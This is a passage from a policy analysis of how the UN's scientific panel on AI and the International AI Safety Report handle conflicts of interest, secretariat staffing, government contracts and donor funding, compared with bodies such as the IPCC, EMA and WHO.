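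How much harm a compromised member could do depends on how the panel makes decisions, which the resolution does not specify. One member in 40 has little power over the wording if a majority can settle it, but if the panel needs consensus, he could hold out for a milder sentence about, say, state surveillance. The British delegate raised this gap on the day of the vote, urging the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. Ukraine's worry would look justified if passages critical of Russian practice became weaker after Neznamov's comments, and exaggerated if he put his name to findings that Moscow disputes. Outsiders may see him endorse such findings, but they will probably never see whether his comments weakened a passage, because the resolution does not require the panel to publish its drafts or its members'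 comments.

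## Written rules on conflicts of interest compared

Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov because of his job at a Russian state bank, and the General Assembly appointed him anyway. A written rule on conflicts of interest is meant to settle such cases before a vote by specifying which ties matter and what happens to an expert who has them. The rules for the two AI panels leave much of this unspecified. Older bodies in climate, health and medicines have fuller rules, as does the European Union's scientific panel on AI. The EU panel, which has 60 members according to its European Commission page, helps regulators enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can alert them to risks from particular models.

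### What a rule has to settle

A conflict-of-interest rule sets out what experts must declare, who reviews the declarations, what happens when there is a conflict, and what the public sees. A reviewer who finds a conflict might exclude the expert, offer them a limited role, require recusal from some of the work, or do nothing.

Small differences in wording change how much experts have to declare. Under paragraph 2 of the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, candidates for the UN Panel must disclose "all conflicts of interest" when nominated and throughout their term. Candidates must judge for themselves which of their interests are conflicts, so a professor who is sure that a company's grant has never swayed her could honestly leave it out. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a wider test for the EU panel. Its experts must declare any interest that could compromise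 their independence, or that others might reasonably think could, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

The UN rule also covers only candidates and members. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and the resolution doesn't require them to declare anything.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after outside reviewers criticised it for not having one. Authors must declare current jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and private research funding if these are significant and relevant to their task. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict if the author has nothing to gain from it. The people who select authors are supposed to balance opinions within the team.

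Paragraph 2 of the UN resolution doesn't specify who reviews conflicts of interest. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) partly fills this gap. It applies because the panel's members are legally "experts on mission", outsiders who carry out tasks for the UN. The Secretary-General may ask such experts for a financial disclosure statement, and either he or the body that appointed them judges whether they have a conflict. The General Assembly appointed the panel, but its 193 member governments are unlikely to review financial disclosures together, so the job probably falls to the Secretary-General. He also chose the candidates, which gives him some reason to judge them favorably.

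The 2002 regulations are firmer than paragraph 2 about what an expert with a conflict must do. Experts may not hold a financial interest in a business, or take an active part in managing one, if they or the business could benefit from their UN position. Anyone in that situation must either dispose of the interest or formally withdraw from the matter. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore does have a recusal rule, although in its first report the panel mentioned only "conduct and accountability" when it referred readers to the regulations.

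Bodies differ most in what they disclose to the public. The EU must publish each expert's CV and declaration. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, keeps its experts' forms in a searchable database, whereas the IPCC treats the forms as confidential. The UN keeps financial disclosure statements confidential. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to the panel to be public but doesn't mention publishing members' declarations.

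One person can therefore face different rules for similar work. Yoshua Bengio sits on both the UN and EU panels (Kahl, 2026, *One Expert, Many Seats*). The EU has to publish his declaration of interests, but the UN doesn't have to.

| Body | What experts declare | Who reviews it | What can follow | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | "All conflicts of interest" | Secretary-General or appointing body | Disposing of the interest, or recusal | Short biographies |
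| Safety Report | Interests of contributors; no set form | Nobody named | Nothing laid down | Contributors' names and, in principle, their interests |
| IPCC | Current interests that are significant and relevant | Elected scientists and a standing committee | Exclusion, with rare exceptions | The exceptions; forms stay confidential |
| IARC | Jobs, research funding, investments and similar ties | IARC staff | A limited role without a vote | Participants' relevant interests |
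| EMA | Ties to drug companies, including shares | Agency staff | Exclusion or restricted involvement | Individual forms, and restrictions at meetings |
| EU AI panel | Any interest that could compromise independence, or seem to | Commission staff | Exclusion, other tasks or dismissal | CVs and individual declarations |

### A scientist with a salary and shares

Suppose a leading researcher earns a salary from a company that builds frontier AI models and owns shares in it. She knows more about how developers test these models than almost anyone outside the industry. She also has a very clear conflict of interest, since a report that leads governments to regulate her employer could cost her money. For the bodies that don't deal with AI, suppose she has the same job and shares at an oil, pesticide or drug company.

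| Body | May she write? | Other ways to take part |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Yes, except on matters that require recusal | Informal consultation |
| Safety Report | Yes, if the chair appoints her | Senior adviser, or a government's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel |
| IPCC | Only if reviewers can resolve or manage the conflict | Comments on drafts |
| IARC | Not about the cancer evidence | Invited specialist or observer |
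| EMA | No | None as an assessor |
| EU AI panel | No | Speaking at a hearing |

How much she could write for the UN Panel depends on what counts as a "matter" in the 2002 regulations. On a narrow reading, she would withdraw only from passages about her employer's own models. On a wide reading, she would withdraw from any finding that might lead governments to regulate frontier AI more or less strictly, which would rule out much of the report. The UN is very unlikely to be using the wide reading, because its list of Panel members includes researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the official commentary on the regulations, part-time experts will usually have other jobs, which is acceptable if those jobs are compatible with their UN role.

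Selling her shares would remove only part of the conflict of interest, since she would still draw her salary. Experts on mission may not accept pay from a company or a government for activities that are part of their UN functions. Panel members work unpaid, so she would come close to breaking this rule if her employer let her draft a chapter during paid working hours. The commentary does not address that case.

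The Safety Report's principles are the loosest. The UK government wrote in 2024 that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The principles include no declaration form, no rule on recusal and no named reviewer for the interests of writers, advisers or the chair. They would allow Bengio either to appoint the researcher and let her write about her employer or to turn her down because of her shares. The principles were supposed to be reviewed before later editions. As of October 2025, four months before the second edition, the government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed only one update since 2024, to the names of the advisers.

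The elected scientists who choose IPCC authors first look for a way to resolve a candidate's conflict of interest, for instance by having her sell shares. If they can't, they normally leave her out. They may make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique if they can manage the conflict, but they must then publicly disclose the conflict and their reasons. An industry salary doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. An economist at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was a lead author of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

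At IARC, she could not join the working group that votes on the classification, but she could attend as an "invited specialist", a category for experts who have both critical knowledge and a conflict of interest. Invited specialists join the discussions and may write on uncontentious subjects, such as how manufacturers make a substance, but they don't vote or write about the cancer data. Her company could instead send her as an observer, to follow the meeting without trying to influence it.

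Neither AI panel has a written role like that of the invited specialist, though one would suit both well. The researcher could explain how developers run a safety test, and people without her ties would write the conclusion about whether the safeguards work. The separation would be imperfect, because her explanation would influence how others interpret the results. But the panel would lose less knowledge than if it excluded her, and the role would keep her further from the findings than the UN's present rule does.

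The EU's rules are stricter. Its experts may not be employees of an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their two-year term. A chatbot subscription presumably doesn't count as such a contract. The regulation doesn't mention shares. If the researcher resigned but kept hers, she would seem to be eligible, though she would have to declare them and the Commission could exclude her from certain tasks. Stock that her old employer still owed her would probably count as a contract. The EMA is stricter about shares, because currently holding any in a drug company is enough to keep an expert out of its assessments.

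This gap may be deliberate. A draft from October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reported that the final text narrowed this to independence from providers. The narrower rule is easier to apply, since the Commission would have struggled to find 60 AI experts with no relevant interests.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent so much on think tanks and universities that managing the panel's conflicts "will be impossible". Such rules do have a real weakness, because a company grant to a professor's laboratory may involve no contract with her personally and so may not disqualify her. But "impossible" goes too far. The Commission can give a task to someone else when the usual expert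 has taken money from the company involved, and with 60 people to choose from, it should often be able to do so.

The company scientist could still speak to the EU panel at a hearing, which its chair may request if at least three members want one. The participants' names and the conclusions then go on a public website. This is a better safeguard than informal consultation at the UN offers, where readers may never learn whom the panel consulted.

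The stricter bodies also have more direct power over companies. The EMA's experts assess individual medicines that manufacturers want to sell, and an alert from the EU panel can lead regulators to investigate a particular model. The UN Panel and the Safety Report survey a whole field and cannot issue orders. Their lack of power is a fair reason for some leniency about who can be a member, but a weaker reason for secrecy about members' interests, because readers of a survey have little to rely on except the people who wrote it.

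### The criticism of the UN Panel

A week after the UN Panel released its first report, Tucker and colleagues complained that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared the panel with the EMA, the IPCC and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They recommended that the UN Panel disclose each member's interests item by item, because its members had warned about the concentration of power in a few AI companies and countries.

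Disclosure was only part of what they wanted. They made five recommendations:

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel assesses evidence, ranks priorities, treats minority positions and decides that it has a consensus.
2. Publish records of the deliberations, such as meeting summaries, the evidence that people submitted and the panel's responses to expert feedback.
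3. Present competing views where members disagree, and state how confident the panel is in each finding.
4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal.
5. Fund the panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

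Tucker and colleagues addressed the first three to the panel and the last two to member states and the UN Secretariat. The fourth should also have been addressed to the panel. The 2002 regulations keep the statements experts file with the Secretary-General confidential, but they don't appear to stop panel members from publishing a list of their own interests. Bengio and Maria Ressa could ask their 38 colleagues to do so without waiting for a resolution.

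Some members may not want their investments on a public website, and a standing committee would take up some of the panel's limited time. A short list of employers, grants, board seats and types of shareholding, without amounts, would address most of the privacy concern and give readers most of what they need.

The critics followed their own advice in a note under the article, which lists the laboratory's funders and discloses that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also one of the panel's donors. Readers can consider these ties when judging the criticism, but they can't do the same for the panel's findings.

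Before the article appeared, the United Nations had argued in its FAQ that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the advice impartial. The panel added in its report that every member had promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise covers instructions, but a member who owns shares in a company could be influenced by that interest without receiving any.

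Two later accounts suggest that the UN has gone further than paragraph 2 requires. Ahmed reported in September 2026 that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times investigated the panel's ties to funders of AI companies. In November, Kahl wrote that candidates' declarations had been assessed before their nomination and that measures, including recusal, had been agreed where necessary. If Kahl is right, the UN has a working procedure, and the critics were wrong to suppose that nobody manages members' interests. But Kahl's account is second-hand and would be more persuasive if the UN published the procedure and named the members with recusal agreements.

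The UN's page of members still had only short biographies in late September, eleven weeks after the criticism. Some mention relevant ties, such as a job at Microsoft or a company that the member founded. None mentions shares in AI companies or research grants from them, and readers can't tell whether any members have these.

It is also unclear whether states saw the declarations before they voted in February. The resolution made them part of the nomination, but Ukraine's delegate based his objection to Neznamov on "available information", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. That information could have come from Neznamov's declaration or from an online search.

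### From rule to enforcement

Good written rules do not guarantee good practice. Declarations depend on the honesty and memory of the people who make them, and an organisation that never checks them against company filings or grant databases will miss omissions. Reviewers may also be reluctant to exclude a famous expert shortly before a deadline. Recusal is even harder to verify, because an expert who leaves the room during a discussion can still argue the same point privately. Ranjit Lall found no clear link between international organisations' autonomy on paper and their performance, which suggests caution in judging panels by their written rules.

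Panels can also check for conflicts more carefully than their written rules require. Bengio might question every Safety Report writer closely about shares and grants, even though the principles don't tell him to. But if nobody publishes the results, outsiders can't tell careful checks from no checks at all.

The public may learn little from a legally required assessment of conflicts of interest. Procurement law required the British government to make one before awarding Bengio's institute, Mila, a contract for work on the Safety Report. Kahl reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister answered that the law requires only confirmation that officials had made one. The public therefore knows only that the assessment exists, and cannot judge whether it was thorough.

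Better evidence of enforcement would come from decisions the organisation had reason to avoid, such as turning down a well-known candidate, moving a task to another expert or dismissing a member. The EMA routinely provides some evidence of this kind. The minutes of its main committees list members whose interests restricted their participation and the agenda items affected, so a reader can compare the restrictions with the declarations in the database. The minutes show that declarations have consequences, although they don't reveal interests that members have hidden.

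A similar list would have been useful for the UN Panel's first report. Its references include Meta's paper on its Llama language models and a post about GigaChat, a model from Sberbank's group. Maximilian Nickel works for Meta and Neznamov for Sberbank. The panel also cited models from China, France, India, Japan and South Korea, so these citations are no sign of favouritism. But the panel takes collective credit for the whole text, and readers can't find out whether either man helped write about his employer's products.

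## Staffing and contract records: who runs the secretariats

The staff who circulated the UN Panel's drafts probably know which members wrote the passages about their own employers, but outsiders can't find out. A secretariat sees every version of a report and most of the comments on it. It has no vote, but its routine work affects what the experts discuss and what the public reads.

Secretariat staff usually propose the timetable, and a professor who receives a long draft on Thursday with comments due on Monday will question fewer sentences than one who has a month. Staff also turn meeting notes into a first draft, and members tend to edit the wording in front of them rather than write their own. Staff often suggest reviewers too, and a reviewer from a chip maker would object to different paragraphs than one from a trade union.

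Staff can also influence when a report is published and what the press is told about it. The UN Panel's first report came out on a Wednesday, and the Global Dialogue opened the following Monday, so delegates had five days to read nearly 60 pages. Many would have relied on the press release. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the release quoted Secretary-General Guterres, who is not a panel member, on the report's "message".

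### A government institute behind the Safety Report

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. It describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". In the institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, its chair listed the interim Safety Report as one of the institute's three "products", alongside its tests of AI models and a software library for running them. That is an odd way to describe an independent report, although the progress report was partly a recruitment pitch. The institute also does research in the field that the Safety Report assesses.

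Bengio sat on the institute's external advisory board at the time, as did the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so he was advising the organisation whose staff were advising him. Staff would probably hesitate to push wording on someone of his standing, but these ties make it harder for an outsider to tell who suggested what.

The UK government set out in its 2024 principles how to settle disagreements about the text. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides; the secretariat has no power to decide at any stage. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

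The secretariat's advisory role is wider than the word "administrative" in the principles suggests. Staff advise Bengio on whom to appoint as writers, lead the formation of the Expert Advisory Panel, and advise on "making the report suitable for a policy audience". The last task is the vaguest. An official might recommend cutting a technical passage because ministers wouldn't understand it or because they wouldn't like it, and readers of the published report couldn't tell which. For the 2025 edition, staff also organised the review in which civil society and industry leaders commented on the text.

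The principles call for an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The exception makes sense for an institute that tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. But the host government could also use it to keep part of the drafting secret, and outsiders would have to trust its reasons.

### The contracts with Mila

The technical specialists who write the Safety Report work for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, not for the British government. In April 2025 officials gave notice that they would pay Mila £720,000 to recruit and employ these specialists, along with designers, copyeditors and proofreaders. No other organisation could compete for the contract. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology awarded it on 19 May, for work from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

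Officials said in the April notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), that they chose the supplier because the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" created a direct link to him that no other supplier could offer. They also cited Mila's expertise in AI safety and its large number of deep-learning researchers.

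The accountability argument is a good one for independence, because if the writers were civil servants, a manager in the ministry would assess their work and could affect their careers. The expertise argument is weaker, since several universities could have recruited AI researchers, and proofreading doesn't have to be done at a deep learning centre. The government did use a separate supplier for translation, under an existing framework agreement. Contracts Finder (2025), its register of public contracts, lists the cost as £62,820.

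This was Mila's second contract for the report. The UK government had awarded Mila the first, worth £200,000, in August 2024, also without competition, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which the government didn't specify in that notice. The two contracts total £920,000.

Employing the writers at Mila protects them from officials, but the chair still depends on ministers. A minister appointed Bengio and later extended his term by 12 months, and the larger contract with Mila covered only ten months. A government that disliked one edition could let both the appointment and the contract lapse without changing the text. There is no sign that any minister threatened to do this, and short terms are normal for a project whose future is uncertain. Still, a chair who wants to produce another edition has a reason to stay on good terms with the minister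 who would approve it.

The April notice records the conflicts assessment for this contract as a single "Yes". A minister defended this in the House of Lords as all that the law requires but, as Kahl points out, did not say whether a summary would follow. The most useful facts to establish would be whether Bengio took part in the decision to hire Mila and whether officials seriously considered anyone else.

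Kahl objects that officials assess each of Bengio's roles separately, but he makes no allegation against Bengio himself. Bengio has chaired the report, advised the institute's research-funding programme and led a project that the programme funds, and no public record shows that anyone considered these roles together. The assessment may have covered some of this. If it did, a one-page summary could show that, and publishing one seems unlikely to do harm.

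### Who serves the Safety Report now

The UK agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat only until they found "a suitable long-term international home". In early 2025 DSIT, the science ministry, expected talks at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes to inform the choice.

A year later, after the AI summit in India in February 2026, a minister told Parliament that "the UK is secretariat", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July the Prime Minister broke up the science ministry and transferred the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The official account, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention the Safety Report. The institute is therefore probably still the secretariat, but the last public confirmation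 of the UK's role predates the move.

The transfer brought the institute closer to the people who decide British AI policy. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and use the technology for economic growth. In September, Jade Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A Safety Report that made AI look too dangerous to deploy quickly would be awkward for the taskforce, and its security adviser helps lead the institute that hosts the report's staff. She may have no involvement in the report.

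It is less clear who is writing the next edition. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, the same day as Mila's contract. As of November, Kahl had found no renewal of the appointment, though ministers may have renewed it without announcing it.

### The UN Panel's secretariat

In paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, states asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for the UN Panel from across the UN system. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, states preferred to draw on the agencies in the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead, rather than give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

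The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed 21 staff at the end of its first report:

| Task | Staff | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 4 | Digital office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Digital office |
| Communications | 3 | Digital office |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

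States got the mix of agencies they had asked for, but the digital office held all the posts in coordination, fundraising and communications. The reason may have been the deadline more than ambition. Organising 40 people on several continents to produce a report in three months took staff, and an office with nine people available would have been an obvious choice.

Amandeep Gill heads both the digital office and the secretariat, where his title is coordinator. He also promotes the UN's approach to AI as the Secretary-General's technology envoy, while the panel the secretariat supports isn't supposed to prescribe policy. Readers can't check whether he keeps these roles separate, although a skilled official can.

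The United Nations describes a broader role for the staff than the administrative one governments wanted, including "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". This wording formally leaves the panel in control. In practice, members have other jobs and are not paid for their panel work, so they will need to request a lot of help from the three people assigned to editing and drafting.

### A partial firewall

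The UN has an unusual arrangement for these three. According to a footnote in the staff list, they report to the panel on the substance and language of its texts, and they report to the UN University, the UN's research institution, on administrative matters. They must also follow the secretariat's timetable and coordination requirements and share what they produce.

Suppose an official in the digital office wants a milder sentence about the concentration of AI in a few companies. The drafter can reply that only the panel decides on content. The official can still complain if the draft is late, but is not the drafter's boss, since the UN University would presumably handle the drafter's leave, pay and contract.

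This protection has two gaps. The drafters share their text with the rest of the secretariat, so the digital office can comment on it early, and a drafter who hopes for a UN career may find those comments hard to ignore. The footnote also does not cover the nine rapporteurs.

A rapporteur normally records and summarises what people say at a meeting. The panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in about three months, so a member who missed several would have depended on notes. The panel has not explained what its rapporteurs did, and some came from agencies with a stake in the subject, such as UNESCO, which promotes its own 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The panel nevertheless wrote that existing tools for building ethics and human rights into AI were fragmented and rarely measured their real-world effects, so if UNESCO's staff tried to protect their agency's work,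 they had little success.

Tucker and colleagues in effect wanted a full firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. Their concern remains even though the UN says the findings don't need its approval and the panel says it had "full discretion" over the content, because staff handle the text long before anyone approves it.

The panel's members described the report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail, which makes the earlier stages more important. A sentence that a drafter or official suggested could stay in the report because nobody objected strongly, even if few members would have written it themselves.

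The UN could strengthen the firewall with few drawbacks by letting the co-chairs decide whether to renew the drafters' contracts and what goes into the press release. Keeping drafts from the digital office until members have approved them would have more drawbacks. Members would lose the help of staff who know which questions delegates are likely to ask, and would have to do much of the coordination themselves.

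### Offices that governments pay for

Governments pay for the staff of other expert bodies too. The Global Partnership on AI had a secretariat at the OECD, but separate centres supported its experts. Canada and Quebec funded one in Montreal for the groups on responsible AI and data governance. France funded another at Inria, its national computer science institute, for the groups on the future of work and on innovation. Each group depended on one host, but no single government paid to support all four, so a government that lost interest could have weakened the work of two groups without affecting the others.

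The IPCC similarly divides the work between a small central secretariat in Geneva and a technical support unit for each of its three working groups. Each unit organises authors' meetings, manages drafts and processes tens of thousands of review comments. The government of a co-chair's country usually pays for the unit. During the IPCC's sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, France, Germany and the UK each supported one.

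As with Mila, a government pays for these units' staff, who work closely with the scientist in charge. The main difference is that the IPCC's member governments elect the co-chairs, including one from a developing country for each working group, whereas a British minister appointed Bengio. Spreading the costs among governments doesn't prevent one of them from withdrawing its support. In February 2025, NASA ended a contract for staff supporting the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, even though one of the group's co-chairs was NASA's chief scientist.

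Once a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. Outsiders can look up a government's request to weaken a sentence in a draft chapter and see whether the authors agreed.

Staff lists and contracts can't show whether anyone influenced what a report says. The UN's list names three people who could have drafted any given sentence in the first report, but not who wrote it or who, if anyone, asked for changes. The Mila contract proves that British money paid the Safety Report's writers, but it doesn't show whether any of them softened a passage with the ministry in mind. A list with no government employees wouldn't prove that a report was independent either, because a minister can still phone the chair to ask for changes.

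The Safety Report's staff already collate the Expert Advisory Panel's comments, so they could publish them with Bengio's replies with little extra work. This would protect the staff from unfair suspicion, since readers could see which changes came from advisers. But most of the advisers are government officials, and some might stop putting their real objections in writing.

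## Accounts and donor lists: who pays for the panels

Accounts and donor lists show who pays for a panel and could therefore stop paying. Two of the UN Panel's 21 staff work on fundraising and logistics, because states asked for an annual report but approved no new money for it. The British government pays most of the Safety Report's known costs.

### Kinds of support

The UN charges its members dues, called assessed contributions. A state that dislikes one report can't easily withhold its share of the panel's costs without falling behind on its dues to the whole organisation. Funding a panel from dues therefore protects it fairly well from a single angry government, but the panel still suffers with the rest of the UN when large states pay late.

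Voluntary money is easier to withdraw. Donors can pool it in a common fund and let the panel or its host decide how to spend it, or they can earmark it for a purpose they choose. Earmarking can change what a panel works on even if nobody interferes with its conclusions.

Help in kind includes meeting rooms, translation and staff on loan. It is hard to value and sometimes harder to replace than cash, since a loaned official who leaves takes their knowledge of the drafts with them. Experts who work unpaid also contribute in kind, and their employers usually bear part of the cost.

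### No new money from the UN

In paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". UN agencies therefore had to find staff and money for it in their existing budgets, which were tight. When Guterres introduced the panel's report on 1 July 2026, he complained that states don't always pay their dues in full and on time, according to a UN transcript. The UN's own rules made this worse. If states owed $100 and paid $80, officials could spend only $80 but then had to return the "unspent" $20 that had never arrived. The day before he spoke, states agreed to a trial in which officials return unspent money only if they have the cash.

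In paragraph 11, states encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions, foundations and others to give voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". They didn't specify whether "public" covers the amount, the purpose and any conditions, and they set no deadline for disclosure. The paragraph applies to the Global Dialogue as well as the panel, so a donor could pay for delegates' flights to Geneva without funding any of the panel's work. It also allows AI companies to give, so OpenAI could pay for the panel's next meeting as long as someone disclosed the contribution.

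### Four donors and no amounts

At the end of the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat thanked four donors for money and in-kind help: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund is part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. The list included no AI companies, and no other donor has been publicly identified since.

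The secretariat wrote that without these four donors, the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". This is plausible given paragraph 10, although thank-you notes tend to exaggerate. The statement doesn't show whether the panel could have managed without any one of them. The panel would depend on Germany if Germany gave 80% of the money, but could probably lose any one donor if each gave a quarter. Tucker and colleagues noted that the secretariat didn't even separate money from help in kind, so either split is possible.

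The list may meet the wording of paragraph 11, if making a contribution public only means naming the donor, but it falls far short of "full transparency". The United Nations FAQ on the panel explains how members stay independent but does not mention donors.

Even with amounts, such a list would omit some money that matters. It leaves out donors to the members' own institutes, although Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out donors to the other work of the UN's digital office, which coordinates the secretariat. For example, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 149 AI grants for 2025 included one to the office, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), though that grant was for a project other than the panel.

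One way to look for influence is to compare what donors want with what the panel wrote. Omidyar Network is a good test because it had stated a preference in December 2023, when it announced $30 million to put immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much space and existing harms too little. If they are right, the panel's emphasis ran against this donor's public preference. That is some evidence against influence by Omidyar, though its priorities may have changed since, and it may have paid for something that didn't affect the text, such as travel.

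The influence of the three governments is harder to test. The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This finding helps governments that want to justify spending on their own computing centres, as Germany, Japan and Spain might. But a panel with no donors would have had the same estimates, and a finding that pleases a donor is suspicious mainly when the evidence for it is weak.

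### Spain's several roles

Spain's support is the best documented. On 13 May 2025 its digital minister signed an agreement to give €3 million to the UN's digital office. *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, calls this the most ambitious voluntary contribution any country had made to the UN on AI governance. The office would use the money to open a division in Valencia, a region recovering from floods, to research AI standards and risk classification. The division would also help with secretariat work for the UN's digital initiatives over two years.

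The General Assembly created the panel more than three months later, so this may not be the contribution for which the panel's secretariat thanked Spain. The timing is still awkward, because Spain signed the agreement while it and Costa Rica were leading the negotiations on the panel, and the digital office later got the job of coordinating the secretariat. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke described UN bodies lobbying governments for stronger mandates. None of this shows that Spain and the office traded favours. Spain also published the amount, whereas the panel's secretariat did not publish amounts for any donor.

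Spain hosted the panel's first in-person meeting in April 2026. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened it in the lower house of parliament by calling for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to his office's page *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (La Moncloa, 2026). That is a policy position, and the panel isn't supposed to take one. The members then discussed the structure and scope of their report and set up a small group to make urgent editorial decisions. So the head of a donor government addressed them shortly before they made choices that affected the whole text. I doubt that one speech changed much, since a public appeal is easy to discount. I would worry more about a private appeal, which accounts would not reveal.

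Bengio told the General Assembly in June that meetings like the one in Madrid would be vital and asked states to keep paying for them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He had a good reason, since 40 people who mostly meet by video need some time together, but it meant a co-chair was asking governments for money 12 days before he gave them his assessment of AI.

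### Unpaid members

At the June briefing, Bengio said the panel's unpaid members usually had two or three meetings a week, and Ressa told delegates that the members had spent much more time than they expected. If each of the 40 members gave one day a week for the 13 weeks before the report, together they gave 520 working days, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

Universities probably bore much of this cost, as did any companies whose researchers did panel work during office hours. None of them appears on the donor list. Unpaid service is also easier for a professor with a light teaching load at a rich university than for a lecturer who teaches five courses a term.

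The EU pays the experts on its AI panel and covers their travel, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*. An expert who needs the fee might hesitate to offend the Commission. But for experts with other jobs, a modest fee is probably a smaller risk to their independence than leaving their employers to pay.

### What Britain has spent on the Safety Report

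The British government has two contracts with Mila and a separate translation contract, worth £982,820 in total. The full cost must be higher, because this figure leaves out the salaries of the secretariat's officials. Other governments contribute their advisers' time, but if Britain stopped paying, the chair would have to find a new employer for his writers and a new office to support them.

The AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat, also has company donors. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to its Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping advanced AI under control, and Microsoft also promised support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project is separate from the Safety Report, and there is no sign that company money pays for the report. But OpenAI's pledge is worth more than five times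 as much as those three contracts, so the institute's managers have a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models the report assesses. The main protection against this influence is that Bengio has the final say over the text.

### The IPCC and the WHO

The IPCC has relied on voluntary contributions since 1989, when its two parent organisations set up a trust fund. Governments pay into the fund, which covers meetings and travel for experts from developing countries, while authors work unpaid. The fund takes in only several million Swiss francs a year, so one large donor matters a great deal. The United States, then the largest donor at roughly $2 million a year, stopped paying in 2017. French President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would fill the gap, and several governments raised their contributions. The IPCC finished its assessment in 2023, well before the US withdrew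 from the panel.

A pooled fund can survive the loss of its largest donor if other donors care enough to replace the money. In 2017, European governments also wanted to show that they still supported climate policy. The UN Panel is too new to count on such committed donors.

Donors who earmark their money can shape an organization's priorities without anyone altering a finding. At the World Health Organization (WHO), dues supplied less than a fifth of the budget by 2020, and donors had tied most of the rest to particular diseases, countries or projects. Polio, which a few large donors wanted to eradicate, received far more than heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill many more people. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their dues in steps to about half of the core budget. Before dues had risen far, the United States announced that it would leave, and the WHO cut its planned budget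 for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

The WHO runs health programmes as well as assessing evidence, so it needs far more money than a panel does. But donors could earmark money for the UN Panel's short briefs just as easily. At the June briefing the EU suggested nine subjects, including labour markets, cybersecurity and children. Ressa listed the members' own ideas, including the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets. If donors pay only for subjects on the EU's list, a brief on courts may never appear, even though no one has opposed it. The UN could make this visible by naming each brief's funder on its cover.

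### Losing one donor of four

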